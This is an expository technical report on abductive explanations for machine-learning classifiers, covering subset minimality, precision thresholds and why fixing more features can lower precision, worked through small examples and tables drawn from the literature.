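# Probabilistic abductive explanations for classifiers: precision thresholds, weak explanations and subset minimality

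## Logical abductive explanations and why removing features one at a time works

An abductive explanation of a classifier's prediction is a set of input features whose current values guarantee that prediction, whatever values the other features take. Abductive explanations belong to formal explainability, the branch of explainable AI that derives explanations from the model's input-output function by logical reasoning. Better-known tools such as LIME and SHAP rely on sampling and approximation. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, argues that their results can be unsound; for example, the same explanation may fit both a declined loan application and an approved one.

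Guaranteeing that the prediction stays the same tends to make explanations long. A probabilistic abductive explanation shortens them by requiring only a high probability that the prediction stays the same. It uses the same terms as the logical version but lacks the property that makes the logical version easy to compute.

### Fixed features, free features and the guarantee

A classifier works on a fixed list of features, numbered 1 to m. Each feature has a domain of possible values, such as yes and no for a medical test or 0 to 10 for a school grade. The feature space is the set of all inputs formed by picking a value for every feature, and the classifier is a function κ that assigns each input one of finitely many classes. The definitions don't depend on how κ computes the class. For example, Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, takes a naive Bayes classifier that computes a probability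 of pregnancy from three test results and outputs "yes" when the probability is at least 0.90. The explanation depends only on which of the two classes the classifier assigns to each of the eight possible inputs.

The instance is the input v = (v₁, …, vₘ) whose prediction c = κ(v) we want to explain. Given a set S of features, those in S are fixed at the instance's values, and the others are free to take any value in their domains. A completion of S is any input that agrees with v on S. If all features are binary and k of them are free, S has 2ᵏ completions.

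The set S is a *weak abductive explanation* when this statement is true:

> for every input x in the feature space: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S, then κ(x) = c.

The word "weak" means that S may contain superfluous features. The set of all m features is always a weak abductive explanation, since its only completion is v itself, so every prediction has at least one. An *abductive explanation* is a weak abductive explanation that is subset-minimal, meaning that none of its proper subsets is a weak abductive explanation.

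Abductive explanations are useful even for models that people usually consider readable. Marques-Silva works through a decision tree for tic-tac-toe positions with five binary features. For one instance, the path through the tree tests all five features, so an explanation read off the path would list five conditions. But fixing features 3 and 5 guarantees the prediction for all eight combinations of values of the other three, and {3, 5} is the only abductive explanation of that instance.

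### An example with two explanations of different length

For example, the classifier f = x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃), defined on three binary features, puts the instance (1,1,1) in class 1. There are eight sets of features to consider.

| Fixed features | Completions | A completion in class 0 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | (0,0,0) | no guarantee |
| {1} | 4 | none exists | abductive explanation |
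| {2} | 4 | (0,1,0) | no guarantee |
| {3} | 4 | (0,0,1) | no guarantee |
| {1,2} | 2 | none exists | weak only |
| {1,3} | 2 | none exists | weak only |
| {2,3} | 2 | none exists | abductive explanation |
| {1,2,3} | 1 | none exists | weak only |

Five sets are weak abductive explanations, and two of them, {1} and {2,3}, are abductive explanations. The set {2,3} has twice as many features as {1}, but it is still subset-minimal because removing either feature breaks the guarantee. A subset-minimal explanation therefore need not be a smallest explanation, which is one with the fewest features. Here, the smallest explanation is {1}.

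Less artificial classifiers can also have several abductive explanations of different sizes for one decision. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) built an admissions classifier on four yes-or-no features: work experience, first application, entrance exam and grade average. An applicant who scores positively on all four has three abductive explanations. One consists of work experience and grade average, and the other two have three features each. They also trained a classifier on 16 congressional votes. It gave 30 explanations for one Republican congressman's record, and the two shortest contain nine votes each.

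### Why single removals are enough

Checking subset minimality directly from the definition is impractical for all but very small sets, because it requires testing every proper subset. A set of 20 features has 1,048,575 of them.

Removing features one at a time works in the logical case because the guarantee is monotone, meaning that if it holds for a set of features, it still holds when more features are added. To see this, let S be a weak abductive explanation and let T contain S. Any completion of T agrees with v on all of T, hence on all of S, so it is also a completion of S. All completions of S receive class c, so all completions of T do too. Equivalently, if a set gives no guarantee, none of its subsets does.

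The argument assumes nothing about the classifier κ. It uses the monotonicity of the condition on sets of features, and κ itself need not be monotone (a monotone classifier is one whose output never falls when an input is raised).

A set S is locally minimal if it gives the guarantee and removing any one feature destroys it. Suppose a smaller subset R of S also gave the guarantee, and choose a feature t that is in S but not in R. Then R is contained in S without t, so by monotonicity S without t would also give the guarantee, which contradicts local minimality. A locally minimal set is therefore subset-minimal, and verifying this for a set of 20 features takes 20 checks instead of about a million. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, trace this observation to work by Goldsmith and colleagues from 2005.

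### One-at-a-time removal, step by step

The standard procedure follows directly:

1. Start with S equal to the set of all m features.
2. Take the features in some order. For each feature i, call a checking routine on S without i: is there a completion in a class other than c?
3. If there is none, drop i for good. If there is one, keep i for good.
4. After the last feature, return S.

The procedure calls the checking routine m times, once per feature. One pass is enough, even though S may keep shrinking after the procedure decides to keep a feature. If the procedure kept feature i, then removing i from S at that point left a set that gave no guarantee. The final S without i is a subset of that set, so by monotonicity it gives no guarantee either. Arenas and colleagues give a version that returns to the start of the list after each successful removal. Its result is also subset-minimal, but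 the number of checks can grow with the square of m.

On f at (1,1,1), in the order 1, 2, 3, the procedure first drops feature 1, because {2,3} still gives the guarantee. It keeps feature 2, because removing it would leave only {3}, and (0,0,1) is in class 0. It also keeps feature 3, because removing it would leave only {2}, and (0,1,0) is in class 0. After three calls, the result is {2,3}. In the order 3, 2, 1, the procedure drops 3 and then 2, keeps 1 and returns {1}. Of the six orders, the two that begin with feature 1 lead to {2,3} and the other four to {1}.

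On images, the order in which features are removed visibly changes the explanation. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, explained small neural networks that tell two handwritten digits apart. When they removed pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, the explanation consisted mainly of the bottom part of the picture. This explanation is logically correct but gives a human reader little idea of why the image is a 3. Starting with the pixels far from the centre gave a different, equally valid explanation.

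The time one call takes depends on the model. Arenas and colleagues note that for a decision tree, the check takes time linear in the size of the tree. For a neural network, Ignatiev and colleagues write the whole network as a system of constraints, add constraints that set the fixed features to their values and require a class other than c, and pass the system to a solver. If the system has no solution, the guarantee holds. With a mixed-integer programming solver, computing an explanation took well under a second on average for datasets of 9 to 32 features. It took about 53 seconds for digit images, which have 784 pixels and so need 784 calls.

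To find a smallest explanation, Ignatiev and colleagues use a different search, which checks one candidate set of features at a time. If a candidate fails, the solver returns a completion in another class, and any true explanation must fix at least one of the features on which that completion differs from the instance. The next candidate is the smallest set that contains at least one of these differing features for every completion found so far. On f, the empty set fails because of (0,0,0), so an explanation must contain 1, 2 or 3. If the search tries {2} next, it fails because of (0,1,0), so the explanation must contain 1 or 3. If it then tries {3}, that fails because of (0,0,1), so the explanation must contain 1 or 2. The only single feature that meets all three conditions is 1, and {1} passes the check. In the worst case the number of solver calls grows exponentially with the number of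 features, and on three of the twelve tabular datasets the search did not finish all instances within the half-hour limit.

### Three names for one notion

Two research groups arrived at the idea independently in 2018, and both of their names for it are still in use. Shih and colleagues called it a prime-implicant explanation, or PI-explanation. An implicant of a Boolean function is a combination of feature values that forces the function to be true, and it is prime if every value in it is needed. The notion comes from the logician W. V. Quine's 1950s papers on simplifying truth functions. A PI-explanation is a prime implicant that is also true of the instance. The prime implicants of f are x₁ and (x₂ AND x₃), and only the first is true at (1,0,1), so that instance has a single explanation.

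Ignatiev and colleagues started from abductive reasoning, which looks for hypotheses that, together with a background theory, entail an observation. The classifier is the theory, the feature values are the hypotheses and the prediction is the observation, hence the name "abductive explanation". Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, gave PI-explanations their third name, "sufficient reason", to set them beside "necessary" and "complete" reasons. They credit Lindner and Möllney with using the term in 2019. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, confirm that the three names correspond. "Sufficient reason" remains in use, for instance in *ReasonX* (2026), which compares sufficient reasons with its own explanations of decision trees.

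For features with more than two values, all three names usually refer to features fixed at the instance's exact value, or at the interval containing it. Darwiche shows that this can hide a more general explanation. In a small decision tree, a person aged 42 with a body mass index of 28 gets the answer "yes". Neither feature can be dropped, so the explanation is the entire instance, expressed as an age of at least 40 and an index from 27 up to 30. But an age of at least 18 and an index of at least 27 would also guarantee the answer, so the conditions can be made more general without reducing their number.

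### The length problem

The most common complaint about abductive explanations is that they are too long for people to take in. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, list length among the main open problems of formal explainability and warn that it may exceed the cognitive limits of human decision makers. In their experiments with naive Bayes classifiers, they set target lengths of nine, seven and four features. The psychologist George Miller proposed in 1956 that short-term memory holds seven items, plus or minus two.

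| Classifier and data | Features | Length of explanations | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, congressional votes | 16 | 9 to 13 | Shih and colleagues |
| Naive Bayes, *adult* | 13 | 6.8 on average | Izza and colleagues |
| Naive Bayes, *agaricus* | 23 | 10.3 on average | Izza and colleagues |
| Naive Bayes, *chess* | 37 | 12.1 on average | Izza and colleagues |
| Decision trees, seven datasets | varies | averages from 4.4 to 8.2, longest 14 | Izza and colleagues |
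| Neural networks, twelve datasets | 9 to 32 | 60.5% of the features on average | Ignatiev and colleagues |
| Neural networks, pairs of digits | 784 | 63.9% of the pixels on average | Ignatiev and colleagues |

Many explanations of decision trees are short enough to read, but one with some 500 pixels is hardly an explanation for a person. Length also varies widely around the average. On one dataset with 14 features, some predictions needed a single feature and others needed all 14. Length depends on the model as much as on the data. For the congressman whose record needed at least nine votes under the naive Bayes classifier, four neural networks trained by Ignatiev and colleagues gave explanations of three to five votes.

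A better search would not shorten explanations much, because most of their length comes from requiring them to guarantee the prediction. On the nine datasets where Ignatiev and colleagues obtained both kinds, the smallest explanations used 52.6% of the features on average, against roughly 58% for those found by removing features one at a time.

For example, suppose a classifier on 20 binary features outputs 0 when exactly one feature is 0, and 1 otherwise, and the instance is all ones. If any one feature is freed while the others stay fixed, setting it to 0 changes the class to 0, so the only abductive explanation contains all 20 features. Yet only 20 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs are in class 0. Arenas and colleagues call the logical notion too rigid for practical use because a single completion in another class, however rare, is enough to rule out an explanation. Like several groups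 before them, they allow a small share of the completions to fall into another class.

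## The precision threshold and weak probabilistic explanations

The share of completions that keep the instance's class is called the precision of an explanation. If every input counts equally, the precision of a set S of fixed features is a simple fraction:

> precision(S) = (number of completions of S in class c) / (number of completions of S).

The set of all features always has precision 1. The empty set fixes no features, so every input is a completion, and its precision is the share of the feature space that the classifier puts in class c. For f = x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃) at (1,1,1), the eight feature subsets have three different precisions.

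| Fixed features | Completions | Completions in class 1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 5 | 5/8 |
| {2} | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| {3} | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| {1} | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| {2,3} | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| {1,2} or {1,3} | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| {1,2,3} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Counting completions gives the same answer as drawing an input at random, with all inputs equally likely, and asking how probable class c is once the input agrees with the instance on S. This second description works for any probability distribution over the inputs:

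> precision(S) = Pr(κ(x) = c | xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S).

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) use this general form in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. The precisions below are for the uniform distribution, under which all inputs are equally likely. Another distribution can give quite different values.

### Adding a threshold

The threshold δ is the lowest precision we accept. A set S is a *weak probabilistic explanation* when precision(S) ≥ δ. As in the logical case, "weak" means that S may contain superfluous features. The set of all features meets every threshold, so a weak probabilistic explanation always exists.

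When precision is a fraction of completions, setting δ = 1 recovers the logical definition, because the fraction equals 1 only if no completion falls into another class. For a general distribution, precision 1 means that the exceptions have total probability zero, which rules them out only if every input has positive probability. For example, if the input (0,1,0) had probability zero, {2} would have precision 1 for f without giving a logical guarantee.

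At δ = 0.75, either feature 2 or feature 3 alone is enough to explain the prediction of f, while the logical explanation {2,3} needs both. Above 0.75, only sets with precision 1 qualify, so for this classifier a threshold of 0.8 is as strict as a threshold of 1.

Izza and colleagues give an example with a decision tree on three features. The first two have four possible values each, and the third has two. The instance is (4,4,2). Fixing features 1 and 3 leaves four completions, all in the instance's class, and {1,3} is an abductive explanation. Fixing feature 3 alone leaves 16 completions, 15 of them in that class, so its precision is 15/16 = 0.9375. The explanation therefore shrinks from two features to one at δ = 0.93, but feature 3 alone would not meet a threshold of δ = 0.94.

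### From anchors to δ-relevant sets

The word "precision" comes from work on anchors, which are short if-then rules that explain one prediction of a model. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) defines the precision of a rule as its expected accuracy on inputs that meet its conditions. Its method searches for the shortest rule with high precision, which it estimates by sampling, without access to the inside of the model. In 2018, Shih and colleagues observed that an anchor can be viewed as a probabilistic extension of their PI-explanations.

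Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues made this connection exact in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019). For a Boolean function under the uniform distribution, they called a set of variables δ-relevant if fixing those variables preserves the function's value with probability at least δ. In the journal version, *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (2021), they explain why they consider δ = 1 too strict for images. An attacker can often change a classifier's prediction by altering a small region of the picture, even one that doesn't touch the object shown. A logical explanation has to fix at least one pixel in every region where this is possible, so it spreads over much of the image even when the object is small.

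The same group also described δ-relevant sets in terms of data compression. In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) treat the fixed features as a compressed version of the input. They measure the loss, or distortion, as half the expected squared change in the classifier's output. If the output is 0 or 1, a completion contributes ½ when its class differs from the instance's and 0 otherwise, so the distortion is (1 − precision)/2. A set is therefore δ-relevant exactly when its distortion is at most (1 − δ)/2. Unlike precision, distortion also applies to classifiers that output a continuous score.

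Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues extended the definition to features with more than two values and to any number of classes in *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021). They also looked for subset-minimal sets, whereas the earlier work looked for the smallest set. Their later paper introduced the name "weak probabilistic abductive explanation", which this report shortens. Bassan and colleagues use the term "δ-sufficient reason" for the same condition.

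An alternative condition in the 2021 paper limits the probability that an input both agrees with the instance on S and falls into another class. This is easier to compute with, but it has the serious weakness that it can accept features unrelated to the prediction. With binary features and the uniform distribution, only one input in 32 agrees with the instance on any given five features, so any five features pass if the limit is 0.05. Precision avoids this problem because it is calculated only over the inputs that agree with the instance on S.

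### One feature instead of 251

Allowing even very rare exceptions can make an explanation much shorter. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) shows this with a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and outputs class 1 if the total reaches a cutoff. The model has 1,000 binary features. The first has weight 1,000, the other 999 have weight 1 each, and the cutoff is 1,250. Every feature of the instance equals 1.

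A logical explanation must hold in the worst case, when every free feature is 0. Without feature 1, the total can't exceed 999, so feature 1 must be fixed. It contributes 1,000, and the remaining 250 must come from 250 other fixed features. Every abductive explanation of this prediction therefore has 251 features.

Now suppose that only feature 1 is fixed. The prediction stays the same if at least 250 of the other 999 features are 1. Under the uniform distribution, each of them is 1 with probability ½, independently of the rest, so the number of ones behaves like the number of heads in 999 tosses of a fair coin. It averages 499.5. For the prediction to change, the number must be 249 or lower, which is at least 250.5 below the average. Hoeffding's inequality states that the number of heads in n tosses falls t or more below its average with probability at most exp(−2t²/n). Here,

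> exp(−2 × 250.5² / 999) ≈ exp(−125.6) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁵⁵.

The precision of {1} is thus greater than 1 − 10⁻⁵⁴, much closer to 1 than the 0.999999 that Subercaseaux and colleagues state. Their appendix uses 445 instead of the average 499.5 and drops a minus sign from an exponent, but the conclusion holds.

Any set without feature 1 has a precision of at most ½, since the class is 0 whenever that feature is 0. So {1} is the only subset-minimal explanation for every threshold above ½ and up to 1 − 10⁻⁵⁴. The other 250 features in a logical explanation rule out inputs that practically never occur under this distribution. If each small feature were 1 with probability 0.2 instead, about 200 would be 1 on average, and feature 1 alone would rarely be enough.

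Experiments on images show a similar pattern. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) compares explanations of different strictness for 50 images of handwritten digits, using the classifier's expected output instead of precision. The explanations become much simpler once the guarantee is even slightly probabilistic.

### How size depends on the threshold

In the example above, the threshold hardly matters as long as it is below 1. In other models, a small increase in δ makes the explanation much longer. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that for any threshold δ and any increase ε, with δ + ε at most 1, there are linear models for which the increase multiplies the size of the smallest explanation by roughly the square root of the number of features. (More exactly, the factor grows at least as fast as d^(½−γ) for d features and any γ > 0.)

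Their construction uses one heavy feature and many light ones, with the cutoff placed so that the outcome is uncertain when only the heavy feature is fixed. For example, take one feature of weight 5,000, another 10,000 features of weight 1 and a cutoff of 10,000. The instance is again all ones. With the heavy feature fixed, the prediction stays the same if at least 5,000 of the light features are 1, which has probability 0.504. Fixing more light features at 1 increases the precision only slowly, because the number of ones typically varies by about 50 around its average and each fixed feature raises that average by a half.

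| Threshold δ | Features in the smallest explanation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 26 |
| 0.95 | about 164 |
| 0.99 | about 230 |
| 0.999999 | about 465 |
| 1 | 5,001 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 25 features. In a model of the same shape with a million light features, it adds 253, so the increase is about ten times as large with a hundred times as many features. The largest increase in the table is the last one, where excluding the final one-in-a-million share of exceptions takes more than 4,500 additional features.

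### Choosing δ

No theorem determines the correct value of δ. Wäldchen and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off, since a larger δ generally requires a larger set. According to *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022), the standard software for anchors uses δ = 0.95. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier rates a restaurant review as positive, and the anchor is the four words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a precision of 0.97.

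With two classes, ½ is a natural lower limit for the precision threshold. Below it, the opposite prediction can be more likely given the fixed features, and it would be odd to call those features an explanation.

Above ½, the right threshold depends on who will use the explanation. Subercaseaux and colleagues imagine a customer who asks why a bank rejected her loan application. The bank lists a few features of her profile and says it would reject 95% of applicants who share them. She would hardly care if the true figure were 94.9997%, but she would notice a longer list. For the bank, however, promising 95% and delivering less would be misleading and could have legal consequences.

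They therefore propose fixing a small tolerance ε and accepting any explanation that is the smallest possible for some threshold between δ − ε and δ + ε. One can aim slightly below the stated threshold to serve the customer, or slightly above it to protect the bank. The result on size shows that a slightly higher threshold can require many more features, so protecting the bank may lead to a much larger explanation.

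One can compute the smallest explanation size for a range of thresholds instead of choosing a single threshold. The rate-distortion function of Macdonald and colleagues does this in principle, as it gives the smallest number of features for each level of distortion. In the example with 10,000 light features, such a curve would show that a threshold of 0.99 requires about 66 more features than 0.95, while complete certainty requires thousands more.

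### When the empty set is an explanation

The threshold δ also has to exceed the overall share of inputs in the class being explained, c, which is the precision of the empty set. Otherwise, the empty set is a weak probabilistic explanation, and it is the only subset-minimal one because it is a proper subset of every other set. For f, this happens at any threshold up to 0.625.

Explanations can become empty even at very high thresholds. The earlier classifier on 20 binary features outputs 0 only when exactly one feature is 0, so about 99.998% of all inputs are in class 1. The logical explanation of the all-ones instance contains all 20 features, which seemed a good reason to tolerate exceptions, but at δ = 0.9999 it shrinks to none. Every other input in class 1 has at least two features equal to 0, and fixing two of these guarantees the class, so its explanation shrinks from two features to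 none.

An empty explanation is accurate, because the classifier nearly always gives this answer, but it contains nothing about the particular instance. This problem is likely when one class is much more common than the other. If a fraud detector clears 98% of transactions, every cleared transaction has an empty explanation at δ = 0.95, provided precision is measured over typical transactions. Flagged transactions still need at least one fixed feature.

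Lopardo and colleagues exclude the empty set by requiring an anchor to contain at least one word. This doesn't solve the problem, because in the example with 20 features, any single feature would then pass at δ = 0.9999, with no reason to prefer one over another. Setting δ well above the predicted class's share of inputs, and reporting that share next to the precision, is more useful. A precision of 0.95 is very informative for a class that covers 10% of inputs but barely informative for one that covers 94%.

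### Explanations that also fit the opposite prediction

Izza and colleagues criticise anchors, LIME and SHAP because an explanation that fits both an approved and a declined loan gives no insight into why the bank declined one of them. Their probabilistic explanations are open to the same objection. For f at δ = 0.75, the condition x₂ = 1 explains why (1,1,1) is in class 1, but (0,1,0) also meets this condition and is in class 0.

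Two explanations can even contradict each other. The instance (0,1,0) is in class 0, and the condition x₁ = 0 has precision 3/4 for that class. At δ = 0.75, "x₁ = 0" is therefore an explanation for class 0 and "x₂ = 1" is an explanation for class 1, and (0,1,0) satisfies both. This can't happen with logical explanations, because an input that met both conditions would have to be in two classes.

Such conflicts are common in practice. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeats the original anchor experiments on three datasets, covering income, repeat offending and loans, with four types of model on each. Anchors for opposite predictions overlapped in every case. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) checked anchors for boosted trees against the strict logical guarantee, which allows no exceptions. On two of its five datasets, more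 than 99% of the anchors failed, which shows that anchors cannot replace logical explanations. But anchors are only meant to have high precision, and the test doesn't show whether their stated precisions are accurate.

The usual reply to the objection is that a probabilistic explanation comes with its rate of exceptions. The customer learns that 5% of applicants with the same feature values get the loan, so an approved applicant among them is no surprise. A threshold above ½ also prevents the same feature values from explaining two different predictions, because their precisions for the different classes add up to 1. The reply depends on the exception rate being correct, which is a reason to calculate the rate from the model where possible.

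Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, make the objection more precise. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the number of ways the model might classify a random sample of inputs, given what the user already knows about the model. If the user knows only that the model is a decision tree, with no limit on its depth, an anchor with precision below 1 is uninformative, even though its precision is stated exactly. With continuous features, a finite sample has probability zero, so a deep enough tree can classify the sampled points in any way and still have the stated precision overall. Anchors with precision 1 are informative, and so are anchors for trees of limited depth.

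This standard depends on which classifications are possible, not on how likely they are. A precision of 0.95 is compatible with a tree that rejects none of the next 100 applicants who match the explanation, but about 95 rejections are expected if those applicants are drawn at random. The result also relies on individual inputs having probability zero. In the decision tree of Izza and colleagues, feature 3 has 16 completions, and the class of one of them, the instance, is known. The other 15 could be classified in 32,768 ways, but only 15 of these are consistent with a precision of exactly 15/16.

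## Why fixing one more feature can lower the precision

Fixing more features can lower the precision, although it never weakens a logical guarantee. The smallest example needs two binary features. Bassan and colleagues use the classifier x₁ OR x₂ at the instance (0,1), which is in class 1. Three of the four possible inputs are in class 1, so the empty set has precision 3/4. Fixing feature 1 at 0 leaves the completions (0,0) and (0,1), and only (0,1) is in class 1, so {1} has precision 1/2. The instance is in class 1 only because feature 2 is 1, and its value for feature 1 makes class 1 less likely.

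### Precision as a weighted average

Take a set S of fixed features and a feature j outside it. Every completion of S has some value u for feature j, so we can sort the completions by that value. The law of total probability then gives

> precision(S) = Σᵤ Pr(xⱼ = u | S) × Pr(κ(x) = c | S and xⱼ = u),

where "S" after the bar means that x agrees with the instance on S. The first factors are weights that add up to 1. For the instance's own value, u = vⱼ, the second factor is the precision of S with j added. The precision of S is therefore a weighted average, and the precision of the larger set is one of the numbers that go into it. If that number lies below the average, fixing feature j lowers the precision. Bassan and colleagues use the same decomposition for continuous features, with an integral in place of the sum.

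For a binary feature, let p be the weight of the instance's value, and let q be the share of class c among the completions with the other value. Rearranging the average gives

> precision(S ∪ {j}) − precision(S) = (1 − p) × (precision(S ∪ {j}) − q).

Fixing a feature lowers the precision exactly when its other value has positive weight and class c is more common among the completions with that value than among those with the instance's value. For x₁ OR x₂, the precision is 1/2 with the instance's value x₁ = 0 and 1 with x₁ = 1, so fixing x₁ changes the precision by ½ × (½ − 1) = −¼. We could always avoid a fall if we could choose the feature's value, because at least one value gives the average precision or more, but an explanation must use the instance's value.

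The average works the same way for features with more than two values. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a decision tree in which fixing feature 3 leaves 20 completions, 14 of them in the instance's class, so the precision is 0.7. Feature 1 has four possible values, and fixing it as well leaves five completions, four of them in the class, which raises the precision to 0.8. The other three values of feature 1 cover the remaining 15 completions, of which 10 are in the class, a share of 2/3. The average over the four values is ¼ × 0.8 + ¾ × 2/3 = 0.7, the same as the precision before feature 1 was fixed. Fixing feature 1 helps here because the precision for the instance's value is above this average.

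Fixing a feature can lower the precision even in a linear model. Subercaseaux and colleagues take a model with weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, a cutoff of 5 and the instance (1,0,0,1,1), whose total of 6 puts it in class 1. Fixing feature 1 alone gives a precision of 1/2. Feature 2 has a positive weight but is 0 in the instance, so it adds nothing to the total, and fixing it as well lowers the precision to 3/8. Fixing it at 1 would have raised the precision to 5/8. Feature 3 is also 0 in the instance, but its weight is negative, so fixing it prevents a subtraction from the total, and {1,3} has precision 7/8. Subercaseaux and colleagues say that features like feature 3 are "helping" the classification and features like feature 2 are "hurting" it. In a linear model with independent features, fixing a feature that hurts never raises the precision, whatever else is fixed. In other models, the same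 feature can hurt or help depending on which features are already fixed.

### A three-feature classifier worked in full

Consider a classifier on three binary features that outputs 0 when exactly two of them are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. The instance is (1,1,1), and all eight inputs are equally likely.

| Fixed features | Completions | Completions in class 1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1), (1,1,1) | 5/8 |
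| {1} | 4 | (1,0,0), (1,1,1) | 1/2 |
| {1,2} | 2 | (1,1,1) | 1/2 |
| {1,2,3} | 1 | (1,1,1) | 1 |

The classifier treats all features alike, so each feature on its own has precision 1/2, and so does each pair. We can check the table by averaging over the two values of the next feature. With no features fixed, the precision is 5/8, the mean of 1/2 for x₁ = 1 and 3/4 for x₁ = 0. With features 1 and 2 fixed, it is 1/2, the mean of 1 for x₃ = 1 and 0 for x₃ = 0.

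The effect of a feature on the precision depends on when we fix it. Feature 1 lowers the precision by 1/8 if we fix it first, leaves it unchanged if we fix it second, and raises it by 1/2 if we fix it last. At δ = 5/8, the empty set and the full set are weak probabilistic explanations, but none of the six other sets is. Arenas and colleagues present a three-feature decision tree in which the empty set and the full set also qualify at the same instance and threshold, but the full set stops qualifying if we remove any single feature.

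The precision falls because the three exceptions, the inputs in class 0, each differ from the instance (1,1,1) in only one feature. Fixing x₁ = 1 therefore keeps two of the three exceptions but only two of the five inputs in class 1. In general, fixing a feature lowers the precision when the instance's value is more common among the exceptions than among the completions that keep the class.

The three-feature classifier is a small version of the classifier on 20 features that outputs 0 when exactly one feature is 0. In the larger version, the precision keeps falling for many more steps as features are fixed at 1. If k features are fixed at 1, there are 2²⁰⁻ᵏ completions, and the classifier outputs 0 on 20 − k of them.

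| Features fixed | Precision |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99998 |
| 10 | 0.990 |
| 12 | 0.969 |
| 13 | 0.945 |
| 16 | 0.75 |
| 18 or 19 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1 |

At δ = 0.95, every set of up to 12 features qualifies, no set of 13 to 19 does, and the full set of 20 qualifies. Fixing features concentrates the completions around the instance, where all the exceptions are. The last exception disappears only when all 20 features are fixed.

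Fixing one more feature can lower the precision below the threshold even when the threshold is too high for the empty set to meet. Let a classifier on four binary features output 1 when x₄ = 1 and the number of ones among the first three features is 0, 1 or 3. Only 5/16 of all inputs are in class 1, so the empty set falls far short of a threshold of 0.6 at the instance (1,1,1,1). The set {4} meets it, with precision 5/8. Adding one or two of the other features to {4} lowers the precision to 1/2, and adding all three raises it to 1.

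### Losses for one instance, gains on average

Fixing feature 1 in the three-feature classifier lowers the precision for (1,1,1) but raises it for most other inputs. Each input's precision is measured with respect to its own class.

| Instance | Class | Precision of the empty set | Precision of {1} |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) or (1,1,1) | 1 | 5/8 | 1/2 |
| (1,1,0) or (1,0,1) | 0 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| (0,0,0), (0,1,0) or (0,0,1) | 1 | 5/8 | 3/4 |
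| (0,1,1) | 0 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

Five inputs gain 1/8 and three lose 1/8, so the mean precision over all eight rises from 17/32 to 18/32. Bassan and colleagues prove that fixing another feature never lowers this mean, whatever the classifier and the input distribution. With two classes and a binary feature, the gain for each setting of the features already fixed is 2p(1 − p)(a − b)², where a and b are the shares of class 1 for the feature's two values and p is the weight of one of those values. This gain can't be negative, because the difference is squared. In this example, the gain is 2 × ¼ × (½ − ¾)² = 1/32.

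The averaged measure shows which features matter to the model as a whole, but it does not explain an individual prediction. A feature that makes predictions more certain on average can make the prediction less certain for a particular applicant whose loan the bank declined.

### Why precision cannot fall from 1

In the logical case, where the precision is 1, fixing another feature cannot lower it if the instance has positive probability. None of the numbers in the average exceeds 1, so the average can equal 1 only if every number with positive weight is 1. The instance's value for the new feature has positive weight because the instance has positive probability, so the precision is still 1 after we fix that feature.

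The same reasoning limits how fast precision can fall from other values. Call 1 − precision the exception rate. The exception rate of S is also a weighted average, in which the rate of S ∪ {j} has weight p. The other terms can't be negative, so

> exception rate of S ∪ {j} ≤ (exception rate of S) / p.

Under the uniform distribution, p is ½ for a binary feature, so fixing one can at most double the exception rate. For a feature with ten equally likely values, the rate can rise tenfold. A rate of 0 stays at 0, but any positive rate can grow. If the precision starts at 0.99, fixing five more binary features one at a time can lower it to 0.98, 0.96, 0.92, 0.84 and then 0.68.

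The 20-feature classifier comes close to this limit, because the first feature we fix multiplies the exception rate by 1.9. A threshold very close to 1 thus slows the loss of precision but does not prevent it.

### What survives and what is lost

Some properties of logical abductive explanations still hold for probabilistic ones. Fixing every feature still gives precision 1, so any precision lost along the way is eventually recovered. Every set that contains a weak abductive explanation also has precision 1. A set that meets the threshold δ also meets every lower threshold.

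When δ is below 1, a set that contains an explanation is not always an explanation itself. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) calls the weak probabilistic condition a "non-monotone predicate" for this reason. Non-monotonicity also matters when removing features, because a set that misses the threshold may have a subset that meets it. Definitions of "minimal explanation" that agree at δ = 1 therefore differ at lower thresholds, although some kinds of model avoid this problem.

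Suppose a bank tells a customer that it rejects 95% of applicants with her income and credit history, or 950 out of 1,000. Of these 1,000 applicants, 200 own a home, as she does. The bank rejects 160 of the homeowners and 790 of the other 800. If the bank adds home ownership to its explanation, the precision drops from 0.95 to 0.80, because it is now calculated over the 200 homeowners instead of all 1,000 applicants. The longer explanation therefore misses a threshold of 0.9 that the shorter one met.

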